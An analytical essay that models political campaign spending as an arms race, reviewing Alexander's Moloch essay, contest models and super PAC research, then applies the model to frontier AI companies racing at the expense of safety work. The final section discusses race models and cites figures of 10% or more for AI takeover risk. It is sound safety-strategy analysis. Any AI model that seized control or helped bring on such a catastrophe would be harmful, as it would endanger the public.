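# Campaign Spending as an Arms Race and as a Model of AI Competition

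## Campaign money in "Meditations on Moloch"

Political candidates need money for advertising, staff, travel and mail, and in the United States they raise much of it from private donors. Critics often call this an arms race, in which each side spends more because the other does, so the spending largely cancels out. If both candidates double their budgets, their chances of winning stay roughly the same, but both owe more to their donors. Critics object both to the waste and to donor dependence, a candidate's need for money from people who want something in return.

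In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) treats campaign donations as one of many "multipolar traps", situations that everyone involved hates but no one involved can stop. The essay, published on his blog Slate Star Codex on July 30, 2014, names these situations after Moloch, a figure in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Its fourteen numbered examples include polluted fish farms, cancer, house prices near good schools and the US Congress.

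A multipolar trap is a competition in which each side sacrifices something they all value to gain an edge, rivals do the same, and all end up worse off. In part II, Alexander describes competitors who are trying to get as much as they can of one thing and get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing another. Those who take it prosper and the rest die out. Once all the survivors have taken it, "everyone's relative status is about the same as before", but their absolute status has fallen.

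Economists already called much of this a "positional arms race", in which rivals' investments offset one another. A reader commenting on Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), a LessWrong forum post about the essay, pointed out that the economist Robert Frank had written about such races. *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), an outline of one of Frank's papers, describes the military version, in which countries pour resources into weapons without changing their relative positions, so an arms control agreement could leave all of them better off. The outline compares such an agreement to an enforceable contract in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

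### Example 13

Campaign money comes up in the thirteenth example, "Government corruption", which is about corporate welfare, the subsidies that governments give to companies. Alexander puts these at around $100 billion a year in the United States, depending on how one counts, and says he knows of nobody who defends them on principle. He suggests they survive because officials compete to get elected or promoted, and winning may depend on donations from corporations, or at least officials think it does. An official who tries to cut the subsidies may lose corporate support, and then lose to officials who promise to keep them.

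The hedge changes what a critic would have to show, because officials act on what they expect money to do. If they all believe that losing a donor means losing the election, they will all protect the donor's subsidy, even if the belief is false. Evidence that money wins few votes would therefore not refute the example. It would make the situation sadder, since officials would be giving up good policy for an advantage that did not exist.

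Alexander does not call campaign fundraising an arms race. He uses that heading for example 8, on armies, where he says countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defence, much of it on missiles that sit unused in silos. In example 13, the donor has something to sell that the official dares not refuse, but Alexander never says that one official raises more because a rival has. It would be an arms race if each side's fundraising also increased the amount the other side needed, making donors harder to refuse.

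The Second Circuit's *Landell v. Sorrell* (2004) supplies that step. The case concerned a 1997 Vermont law that limited spending by candidates for state office and donations to them. The judges wrote that "the arms race mentality has made candidates beholden to financial constituencies". Peter Smith, a former lieutenant governor, had testified that candidates "just keep building the bank because you never know what's going to happen". Another witness, Cheryl Rivers, recalled a lawmaker who would not sign a bill because it would offend food manufacturers, when an earlier bill had already cost "the drug money". The court also found that officials' positions on issues depended heavily on "a belief" that opposing too many interests would cut them off from funds. This is very close to Alexander's hedge. Rivers and several other politicians had joined the case to defend the law, and Vermont campaigns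 were small (the law allowed a candidate for governor $300,000). The testimony is good evidence of how candidates there saw their position, but much weaker evidence that the money decided elections.

Researchers use the term in the same sense. Cox, for instance, describes a "closely matched arms race" between the super PACs of the two American parties. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

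### How bad a trap

Alexander sorts his examples into two classes. In the first ten, competition is so intense that anyone who refuses a sacrifice is eliminated, and it continues until competitors have nothing left to sacrifice. In examples 11 to 14, which cover education, science, corporate welfare and Congress, he thinks an outside force, usually social stigma, keeps competition "insufficiently intense", so the system still works fairly well but wastes resources and fails to improve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, reads the division as one between perfect and imperfect competition. He adds that governments are "only finitely corrupt", since they hand out relatively small amounts of corporate welfare and few seize most of the available wealth.

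The wording of example 13 doesn't fit well with its place in the list. Officials who cross the corporations risk being "outcompeted", the same word Alexander uses for the capitalist who pays decent wages and, in an example about an overcrowded island, for the rats who limit how many nuts they eat. He also names no stigma or other force that shields the official. The mechanism looks like that of the first class, where those who refuse to make a sacrifice lose their places to those who will. The example is mild because the sacrifice is small. A donor wants a subsidy kept or a rule left alone, and once the donor has that, the official has little reason to give more. Competition for a seat can be fierce even when it requires little sacrifice. Alexander therefore seems right to rank the harm low, but weak competition is a doubtful explanation for it.

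Part III of the essay offers a better explanation. Alexander asks there why things are not worse, and one of his answers is that some competitions reward people for serving human values. A politician, for example, wins partly by giving voters what they want. He warns that this is fragile, because good policy has to go as soon as "the slightest disconnect" opens between it and electability. His example does not involve donors: politicians will not shorten prison terms for fear of looking soft on crime. But the same reasoning applies to donors. Voters limit how much an official can sell, and the limit is loosest on matters they are not following, such as a subsidy few of them have heard of.

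*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a point-by-point reply on the blog Nintil, raises the more basic objection that example 13 is "not a case of Moloch", because the corporations, their employees, and politicians who believe they are protecting jobs do want the subsidies. The outcome is not inevitable either, since New Zealand, unlike Europe and the United States, does not have runaway farm subsidies. The first point counts against Alexander's claim that everyone would see abolition as best, but it is a weaker argument against the existence of a multipolar trap. Such a trap requires the competitors to end up worse off, and the competitors here are the officials, not the corporations that receive the subsidies. The objection does hold for an official who sincerely favours the subsidy, because that official has given nothing up.

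AI has a different role later in the essay. Drawing on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Alexander expects machines far more intelligent than people. They might destroy everything humans value in pursuit of some arbitrary goal or, if they shared human values, end such traps for good. He does not discuss companies that cut safety work to keep up with rivals. His closest point is a warning that a society which refuses to research strong AI must still face outsiders who have not refused. The idea that campaign donations are a good model for frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models, is therefore not Alexander's, and it still has to be tested.

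### The argument in five premises

To make such a test possible, the argument needs a form that does not mention elections.

1. Rivals compete for relative position, so that one side's gain is another's loss.
2. Some resource improves a competitor's odds, or competitors think it does.
3. Getting more of the resource costs something that all of them value.
4. Rivals can match whatever one of them does.
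5. No agreement binds them to hold back.

Given all five, every side makes the sacrifice and none keeps the advantage. In campaigns, the resource is money and the value given up is independence from donors. The Second Circuit put nearly as much weight on time, since asking for contributions takes hours away from constituents and legislation.

Vermont's experience bears on the fifth premise. The state had tried voluntary spending limits, and the legislature examined how they had broken down before it passed mandatory ones. The appeals court leaned toward finding the state's reasons strong enough, but sent the case back for more fact-finding on whether a less restrictive law would be enough. In *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006), the Supreme Court then held that the spending limits violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American candidates may still accept a limit in return for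 public funds, but a legislature cannot impose one on a candidate who refuses.

### A contest with numbers

In a simple model that combines these premises, two equally popular candidates seek a seat that both value at $8 million. Each candidate's chance of winning equals her share of total spending, and raising a dollar takes a dollar's worth of her money or effort. Economists call this a Tullock contest, and *Leveling The Playing Field* (2015) uses one to model campaign spending by two candidates.

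If she spends x and her rival spends y, both in millions, she can expect 8x/(x + y) − x. Another dollar is worth spending until it adds only a dollar to the first term, which happens when 8y/(x + y)² = 1. The candidates are alike, so x = y, and the condition becomes 8/(4x) = 1, or x = 2. Each spends $2 million, a quarter of the $8 million prize. Their odds are even, as they would have been at any other equal level of spending, and each can expect $2 million after subtracting the $2 million spent. The general formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the same answer. With costs of this kind, N equal rivals together spend (N − 1)/N of the prize, which is half for two candidates and two thirds for three.

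Now suppose a law caps spending at $1 million. The odds are still even, but each candidate's expected gain rises by $1 million to $3 million. Without the law, the candidates could promise each other to stop at $1 million, but the promise would not hold. The table shows one candidate's expected gain if each chooses between the two spending levels.

| | Rival spends $1m | Rival spends $2m |
|---|---|---|
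| **She spends $1m** | $3.00m | $1.67m |
| **She spends $2m** | $3.33m | $2.00m |

Spending the second million leaves the candidate about $333,000 better off whatever her rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both spend it, and each gains $2 million instead of the $3 million they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It is not zero-sum, because the candidates' combined gains fall from $6 million to $4 million, even though their chances of winning always add up to one. One reader used the term "zero-sum" when summarising the essay under Armstrong's post, and another noticed that it did not fit.

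So far the candidates have lost only money. Suppose that the first million comes from supporters who ask for nothing, and the second only from a donor who wants a subsidy kept. A candidate who dislikes granting the favour, but would put the cost to her at less than $333,000, still takes the money, and so does her rival. Both grant the favour, but the odds stay even, so neither gains anything. A candidate who cares more than that about her independence will refuse, but she wins only one time in three against a rival who accepts. Over many elections, most seats go to the people who mind least, and those who mind more are, in Alexander's word, "outcompeted".

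Much of this depends on the candidates being equal. If fundraising is twice as costly for one of them, the better-connected candidate spends about $1.78 million against $0.89 million and wins two times in three, so the spending no longer cancels out. A cap of $800,000 would restore even odds and cut the better-connected candidate's expected gain from $3.56 million to $3.2 million. In the lobbying model of *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a cap may even raise total spending, because restraining the lobbyist with the most at stake encourages the weaker one to compete harder.

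The model also assumes a fixed value for how strongly money affects the odds. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula for Tullock contests in which that strength can vary. If two candidates compete for a seat worth $8 million, doubling the strength makes each spend $4 million, which uses up the seat's whole value. At a tenth of the original strength, each spends $200,000 and there is hardly a trap. But candidates set their budgets by how strong they believe the effect is. Two candidates who wrongly believed in the original strength would still spend $2 million each. Their results would give them no reason to change their minds, because equal spending produces even odds whether or not money works.

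## What research shows about campaign money and donors

The argument combines two claims, that campaign spending is an arms race and that this race makes candidates cater to donors. Two candidates could spend heavily and cancel each other out without owing anyone favours, if their money came in small sums from people who simply liked them. Donors could also get favours without an arms race, from a candidate whose spending won the election. So far, the evidence for the arms race is stronger than the evidence that candidates cater to donors.

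### Spending that cancels out

Super PACs make a good test because they arrived all at once. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision freed corporations and unions to spend on election advertising, and an appeals court ruling that relied on it then made super PACs possible. Cox (2026), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on U.S. Elections*, modelled congressional elections from 2010 to 2020 and found that super PAC spending by the two sides prompts offsetting responses, so its net effects are limited. Cox (2024), a working version of the same paper, covers House elections from 2002 to 2018, so its figures may differ from the published ones.

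Cox models each election as a game in stages. Candidates decide whether to run and whether to take a moderate or an extreme position, committees decide how much to spend on the primary and then on the general election, and voters choose. He uses data to estimate what each player wants and what extra spending does, then simulates the elections without super PACs, letting everyone else choose again. The effect of spending is hard to measure because money goes to candidates who would have done well anyway. To deal with this, Cox uses changes in the incomes of donors who live in other states. When their incomes fall, a committee has less to spend, for reasons that should have little to do with the district where it is spending.

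Without any super PACs, the Republican share of the general-election vote would fall by an average of 2.2%, though the confidence interval just includes zero. Republicans might lose six or seven of the 325 seats in the sample, which matters when the House is closely divided. Total general-election spending would drop by only 3%, because candidates, parties and other committees would spend 8.5% more.

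Cox then models a ban on Republican super PACs only, and Republicans lose a further 1.03 percentage points. Since 2.2% of a vote share near one half is about 1.1 points, the one-sided ban roughly doubles their loss. An arms race should produce this pattern, and Cox concludes that candidates and donors are right to worry about being outspent. But the effects are modest in both cases, partly because super PACs spent nothing in about half of the general elections, which pulls every average towards zero.

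The evidence that each side spends more *because* the other does is weaker. When Cox simulates a ban on all outside groups, Republican candidates raise their own spending by 15.8% to replace the lost help. When the Democratic candidate also spends nothing, the Republican still spends 1% more than in reality. A rough comparison of these two averages suggests that the opponent's money accounts for only about an eighth of the Republican's budget. Cox attributes the competition to strategic response, but his simulations suggest that candidates would spend most of the money anyway because it wins votes. They can still be in a trap, since in the $8 million contest, too, the second million was worth spending whatever the rival did.

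Campaign money matters because it moves votes. Drawing on older estimates, *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) puts the effect of another $100,000 in a typical House race at probably no more than one percentage point. Cox estimates that if a candidate spends an extra $438,000 and nobody responds, the ratio of her votes to non-voters rises by 21%. In his voting model, that would give her about 55% of the votes cast in a race that would otherwise have been tied. This is also roughly a point per $100,000, though a dollar was worth less by then. His estimate is imprecise, with the top of its confidence interval more than six times the bottom. Super PAC money has a smaller effect, perhaps because candidates get cheaper advertising and stay closer to their own message.

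A five-point swing decides a close race but doesn't change the winner in a district that one party wins by thirty points. That may be why people disagree about whether money matters even when they look at similar numbers. *How Money Drives US Congressional Elections* sharply disputes the view, common among political scientists and journalists, that money matters little.

### Tullock's puzzle

Gordon Tullock, the economist for whom the Tullock contest is named, asked in 1972 why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending was then about $200 million, while federal spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that the puzzle remained in 2000. Defence firms and their associates gave $13.2 million that year, and the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. By one estimate they cite, $192,000 in sugar industry contributions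 in 1985 preserved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If favours were that cheap, companies should have been eager to buy them. Yet 40% of the Fortune 500 had no political action committee, the fund through which a company's managers give, and only 4% of such committees' donations to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000.

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most campaign donors are not buying anything. About 21 million Americans gave an average of roughly $115 each in the 2000 elections, and the researchers think they gave much as people give to charity, because they cared about politics and could afford to. Campaign spending doubled in real terms between 1976 and 2000 but showed no trend relative to national income. In elections for governor, spending rose with personal income but not with the size of the state's budget, which is hard to reconcile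 with the idea that donors were bidding for a share of that budget.

A flat share of national income is evidence against a spiral of ever-higher spending, but it is consistent with an arms race in which spending has stabilized relative to income. In the $8 million contest, the candidates spend a fixed fraction of what the seat is worth to them, so if seats gain value as the economy grows, spending grows at the same pace. The 2003 figures fit such a contest fairly well. Evenly matched rivals should spend the most, and House candidates in the 1990s together raised about $1.35 million in races decided by less than five points, compared with about $400,000 where the margin exceeded thirty. Tullock was also comparing spending with what donors have at stake, while the candidates are competing for a job.

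The finding of a flat trend is also old. The Center for American Progress reports in *Undoing Citizens United and Reining In Super PACs* that spending by outside groups rose from $144 million in 2008 to $4.2 billion in 2024. The Center is a think tank that campaigns against super PACs, but an increase that large far outpaces economic growth.

Five years after the Moloch essay, Alexander took up the puzzle in Slate Star Codex's *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds* (2019). He pointed out that Americans spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections and $12 billion a year on almonds. He blamed the low election spending on a coordination problem among donors. No corporation wants to pay for friendlier laws while its competitors "free-ride on its hard work", so corporations give token amounts.

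In the example from 2014, officials protect subsidies for fear of losing corporate donations, but they have little to lose if corporations give only token amounts. The example and the finding could both be true if officials compete so hard for money that a donor gets a great deal for very little. Ansolabehere and colleagues considered models in which legislators compete for the money of a donor who has no rivals, and found them unrealistic. Such high returns should attract more donors, yet most firms gave nothing.

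### What donors get

Whether an arms race makes candidates more reliant on donors depends on who gives the extra money. In the 1990s, political action committees supplied 46% of campaign funds in safe House seats but only 31% in the closest races, where candidates needed the most money. The extra money came mainly from individuals giving less than $500. On those figures, closer races made candidates less reliant on organised interests. In the $8 million contest, by contrast, the extra money was assumed to come from a donor who wanted a favour.

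*Democracy Under Siege* (Stryker and Neff, 2026) describes private funding of federal elections as at record levels, with most of it coming from a few very wealthy people and organisations. The Center for American Progress calculates that the top 1% of super PAC donors gave 77% of the money in 2012 and 97% in 2024.

*Campaign Finance and Voter Welfare with Entrenched Incumbents* (2006), by the political scientist Scott Ashworth, models how such money could turn into favours. Each candidate has good news about herself that she can reveal only through advertising. Interest groups pay for the advertising, and in return she promises them favours if she wins. Voters know this, so when they see an advertisement they infer that the candidate has merits but has probably promised favours, and they weigh one against the other. Incumbents get better terms because a promise from the likely winner is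 worth more to a donor, and sometimes their advantage is so great that no serious challenger appears. Unlike the spending in the $8 million contest, this spending is not pure waste, because voters learn from it. Voters' suspicion also limits how many favours a candidate can profitably promise.

Researchers have mostly looked for favours to donors in roll calls, the recorded votes of legislators. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 such studies and found that in three out of four cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes against the donors' wishes. They then tested the effect in the US House from 1978 to 1994, using the score from 0 to 100 that the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gives each member for voting its way. In a simple comparison across members, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees was associated with at most 2 more points,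 compared with a difference of more than 30 for a change in the party holding the seat. When they compared each member only with the same member in other years, they found that members did not vote more with business when they received more money from it.

This is good evidence against the idea that donors buy votes one at a time, but weaker evidence against Alexander's example. Comparing a legislator only with herself misses any influence that has been constant, because that influence is part of her usual voting record. If both candidates for a seat have promised to leave a subsidy alone, the winner's votes won't reveal who funded her. The subsidy may also never come to a vote, which is roughly what its beneficiaries want.

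In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether donors get more access to members of Congress and their senior staff. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices to meet with about a dozen of its local members, all of them campaign donors, who supported a bill to ban a chemical. Emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices described the attendees as donors, while the rest described them as constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff came to the meeting in 12.5% of the offices told about the donations and 2.4% of the others. For any senior official, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%.

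Random assignment makes this far better evidence of cause and effect than the roll-call studies, though it rests on few cases. The 12.5% is eight offices and the 2.4% is three. The donors got slightly fewer meetings overall, but with more important people. The same share of offices in each group later backed the bill, but only nine legislators did so in all, which is too few to show whether access changed anything. On the other hand, the treatment was very mild compared with a large donation. The emails only briefly mentioned donating and never claimed that anyone had given to that particular legislator.

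Fundraising takes up legislators' time whether or not donors get anything in return. Kalla and Broockman note that legislators choose to spend several hours a day raising money, a loss of time that also troubled the Second Circuit. Alexander returned to the puzzle in 2025 on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, after political consultants told him that even members with no chance of losing exhaust themselves raising money. Candidates can pass on money given directly to them to colleagues or the party, and the goodwill this earns helps them get leadership posts. A politician with a safe seat can therefore still be competing with colleagues to raise money.

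A donor can also threaten to fund the opponent. Such a threat leaves even less trace in the records than access does, because a legislator who gives in receives no donation and faces no attack. Alexander's main case is Fairshake, a super PAC backed by the cryptocurrency industry, which raised $260 million for the 2024 elections. The pro-Israel group AIPAC, long the most feared single-issue spender, raised $87 million. Fairshake spent $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a critic of cryptocurrency who was running for the Senate in California. The advertisements accused her of mistreating her staff and did not mention cryptocurrency, which few voters care about. She came third in the primary. That May, the House passed a bill the industry wanted, with votes from both parties.

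Alexander concedes that nobody can prove Porter would otherwise have won. It is also weak evidence that 85% of the candidates Fairshake supported won their primaries, since it also gave to safe incumbents. But, as with the donations in example 13, the threat works if politicians believe it. Ansolabehere and colleagues expected new donors to enter if political money paid so well, and Fairshake looks like such an entrant, about twenty years later. Alexander says he still does not know why the oil or arms industry never tried this. Donors from the AI industry have since set up their own super PACs.

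Pressure from hostile money need not be bad for voters, and a theory that counts every concession as a loss will miss this. In Cox's simulations, removing super PACs makes Democratic incumbents about 1.4% more likely to take an extreme position. He attributes this to Republican super PACs, which make the general election more dangerous for these incumbents and so push them towards the centre. He also finds that general-election voters tend to prefer them there. The effect is small, and incumbents who move to the centre are still giving way to money, but in a direction many of their voters like. Prato and Wolton's *Higher campaign costs are not necessarily bad for voters* describes close elections as an arms race in promises to constituents. In their model, more expensive advertising makes candidates in close races promise less, but it can push the underdog in a lopsided district to promise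 more.

### Restraint by agreement

American courts allow few compulsory limits on campaign spending, and American Promise's *Campaign Finance Roundup July 2026* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had also struck down limits on party spending. Candidates who want to limit spending therefore have to agree to do so themselves, as Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren did in their 2012 Massachusetts Senate race. Under their "People's Pledge", if an outside group advertised on a candidate's behalf, that candidate would pay half the cost from campaign funds to a charity the opponent chose.

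The penalty took 50 cents from a candidate for every dollar an outside group spent to help that candidate. Those 50 cents would have bought more advertising than 50 cents of a super PAC's money, because television stations must sell time to candidates at their lowest rate but may charge super PACs what they like. *Market-Based Campaign Finance Reform* (Cox and Warshaw 2025) estimates that super PACs pay 40% to 100% more. The candidate therefore lost advertising that would have cost a super PAC 70 cents to a dollar, so the group's dollar helped the candidate little or not at all.

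Outside money made up 9% of spending in Massachusetts, compared with 62% in Virginia, 64% in Wisconsin and 47% in Ohio, which also had competitive Senate races that year. Common Cause's *A Plea for A Pledge* (2013) adds that 36% of television advertisements in Massachusetts were negative, compared with 84% in the other three states. Common Cause was campaigning for more pledges, and three races make a small comparison group, but the gap is very wide, and national groups that had already spent millions in Massachusetts cut back once the pledge took effect. Dooling reported on the website PR Watch that October that groups were shifting some money into direct mail, automated phone calls and canvassing. The pledge also didn't limit what Brown and Warren could raise for themselves, so the two candidates could keep trying to outspend each other even with outside groups largely shut out.

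Few candidates copied the pledge. Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) counted many more proposals that year, after Public Citizen and Common Cause had written to candidates urging them to sign. But both candidates have to agree, and Cox and Warshaw explain that one of them invariably expects to gain more from super PACs and so refuses. A cap in the $8 million contest likewise hurt the better-connected candidate. Brown's record fits this explanation. Early in 2012 the pledge seemed to favour him, because he was slightly ahead in fundraising. When he ran again in New Hampshire, outside groups were spending heavily on the race, and he turned the pledge down, as Common Cause complained in *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate N.H. Senate Contest*.

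Cox and Warshaw propose a substitute that needs only one willing candidate. She would buy insurance against super PAC attacks, and if one occurred, the insurer would pay her up to twice what it had expected super PACs to spend. They compare this to mutually assured destruction, since a super PAC may stay out of the race if it knows its spending will trigger a larger response. No insurer has yet offered such a policy.

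## Do AI companies face the same game?

The five premises can also describe competition among frontier AI companies. The prize is leadership of a market that the companies expect to be enormous, and perhaps the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Only one company can be first. The companies compete on speed rather than campaign money, and speed requires computing power and the capital to pay for it. The value they give up is safety, which means testing models for dangerous behaviour, learning how to prevent it, and taking the time to do both before a release.

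In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models companies that divide their computing power among customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. All three use the same chips, so a company must cut one use to expand another. If one company speeds up, its rivals can buy chips to keep pace, and no binding agreement stops them. Several company heads seem to see the lack of an agreement as the obstacle to slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

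It is harder to say who plays the donors' role in AI. Investors, large customers and governments supply the money and want something in return. But the donor in Alexander's example wants what the official gives up, while an investor wants growth and doesn't want weak safety for its own sake. AI companies lose safety mainly by hurrying, and a company that needed no investors would still hurry if a rival were close behind. Compared with campaign spending, AI competition therefore has less of the bargain between donor and official and more of the arms race that the Vermont judges described.

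### Who bears the loss

Favours to donors mostly harm the public, and the candidates in the $8 million contest left that harm out of their calculations, whereas an AI disaster could ruin the company that caused it as well as harm the public.

Suppose two equal companies seek a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be hasty or careful. A hasty company beats a careful one three times in four, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Only a hasty winner can cause a disaster, which happens with probability r, destroys the prize and leaves each company with a loss of 100. If both are careful, each can expect 50. At r = 5%, a hasty winner can expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, so choosing haste against a careful rival raises a company's expected gain from 50 to 0.75 × 90 = 67.5.

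| Risk (r) | Haste against care | Both hasty | Care against haste | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.5 | 42.5 | 21.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 45 | 20 | 10 | Assurance game |
| 50% | 0 | −25 | −12.5 | Care is always better |

When r is 5%, a company does better by being hasty whatever its rival does, yet both companies would prefer that both be careful. When r is 20%, a company does best by matching its rival, which makes this an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. It should then be careful if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be. Haste stops being the better choice against a careful rival at r = 1/6, and against a hasty one at r = 1/3.

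These thresholds depend on who bears the loss. If a disaster destroyed the prize but did the companies no other harm, the thresholds would rise to 1/3 and 1/2. If the winner kept the prize and only the public suffered, companies would gain from rushing at any level of risk, much as candidates gain from favours. The campaign comparison therefore fits harms that fall mainly on outsiders, such as fraud or invasions of privacy, better than it fits a catastrophe that harms everyone.

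The companies act on what they believe about the risk, just as officials act on what they believe about donations. They must judge both how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. If the risk is 10% and each company would lose 100 in a disaster, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each would lose 300, they are in an assurance game, and if each would lose 900, being careful is always better.

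*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, makes a similar calculation. In its model, the race becomes an assurance game when the risk of disaster reaches 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 50% if the two are equal. The two-company game changes at a lower risk because careful companies still compete for the prize, while in the post restraint means that nobody builds the machine. The post also reports that Amodei and Musk have put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. Those figures are not estimates of r, the danger that haste adds, but they are high enough to make the prisoner's dilemma doubtful as the default model.

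A company may also think that its own haste is safer than its rival's. Suppose each company puts its own risk at 5% and the other's at 20%. Haste is then worth 67.5 against a careful rival and 35 against a hasty one, while care is worth 50 and 10 respectively. Both companies therefore hurry, even though each believes the other's risk is high enough to justify mutual restraint.

### What published models add

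*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled the race formally a year before Alexander's essay. Each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much teams mind losing to each other, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

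If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is the maximum possible skill, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With µ and e equal to 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to zero and 60%.

Knowing rivals' progress usually raises the risk of disaster. If everyone's skill is public, the chance of disaster for the same two teams rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader can see how close the runner-up is and cuts safety more as the gap narrows. When each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams then cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

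Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy, because the firms in their model can respond to each other over time. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

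If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). The firms cannot sustain restraint when the disaster rate, suitably averaged, is below that figure. A firm that slows down while its rival races regardless gives up (1 − g)α, and when the disaster rate is above this second figure, racing at every point is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two figures, either racing or restraint can last. In one numerical case from this middle range, the leader still races, even though slowing while its rival keeps racing would earn it only about 1.5% less than racing at once.

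In the lowest band, both firms earn more by racing together than by holding back together, so it is not a prisoner's dilemma, despite its resemblance to the one in the table. The firms have no reason to want an agreement, whatever the public may want. Where both would prefer restraint, each can hold the other to it by threatening to race for good, but only if each can see what the other is doing. In the middle band, restraint fails if a firm can develop a system in secret for long enough to build a lead that its rival cannot undo. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to drop. Companies that release one AI system after another look more like the firms in the newer model, whose results support openness about unreleased systems.

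Gan estimates how much of the danger comes from rivalry, using a scenario in which three companies race to build AI that surpasses human scientists. They reach it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. A company that slows alone removes only its own third of the danger and also falls behind in the contest for the prize. Gan attributes about 65% of the gap between the two risks to that contest, or 44% if the starting risk is 25%. These figures are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that companies race at the assumed speed, which guarantees that the contest accounts for a large part of the gap.

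In this model, requiring more safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe less than one might expect, because companies respond by racing faster. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises a harder problem for the idea that fear of disaster restrains companies. If a disaster hurts everyone regardless of who causes it, the loss counts equally against care and haste, so it cancels out when a company compares them. The two-company game only partly avoids this problem, because a careful company sometimes wins and prevents the disaster. If one hasty company creates the whole risk no matter who wins, then at r = 50% the payoff against a hasty rival is −37.5 for care and −25 for haste. Haste remains the better reply to a hasty rival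 at any risk short of certainty.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) builds a model on this assumption. A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all developers end up equally strict. How strict they can be depends only on the developer that values winning most relative to disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that firms may race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit firms that stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

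The models give different results for how the number of competitors affects risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding firms increases both speed and risk, and Gan's main case gives the same result. In Polborn's earlier model, two rivals are the worst case when the prize is small compared with the loss, because in a larger field a little extra recklessness is less likely to change who wins. Breaking up or merging AI companies is therefore a less certain remedy than a rule that applies to all of them.

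### Where campaigns and AI differ

Campaign advertising largely cancels out, while spending on AI yields products that people use. When the risk is low, the value of those products can remove the trap. If earlier products earned each company an extra 10 when both hurried, mutual haste at r = 5% would give each 52.5, more than the 50 from mutual care. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. Two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, but unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players do better once that risk passes about 13%. Useful products raise the risk at which companies would want to slow down, but they don't protect outsiders who would be hurt in a disaster. The experiment's main finding, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, also suggests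 that companies may hurry most when they are losing.

Elections are held on set dates and then held again, while an AI race has no agreed finish and may happen only once. The lack of an end date doesn't necessarily make restraint harder, because threats to retaliate work best when nobody knows which round is the last. Without a set date, companies can also choose when to move. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage leads to premature releases, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experience. Having no second chance would be a more serious problem. Voters can remove an official who sold favours, and a legislature can repeal a bad law, but a company cannot learn from a disaster that ends the race, and its rivals cannot punish it once its lead is decisive.

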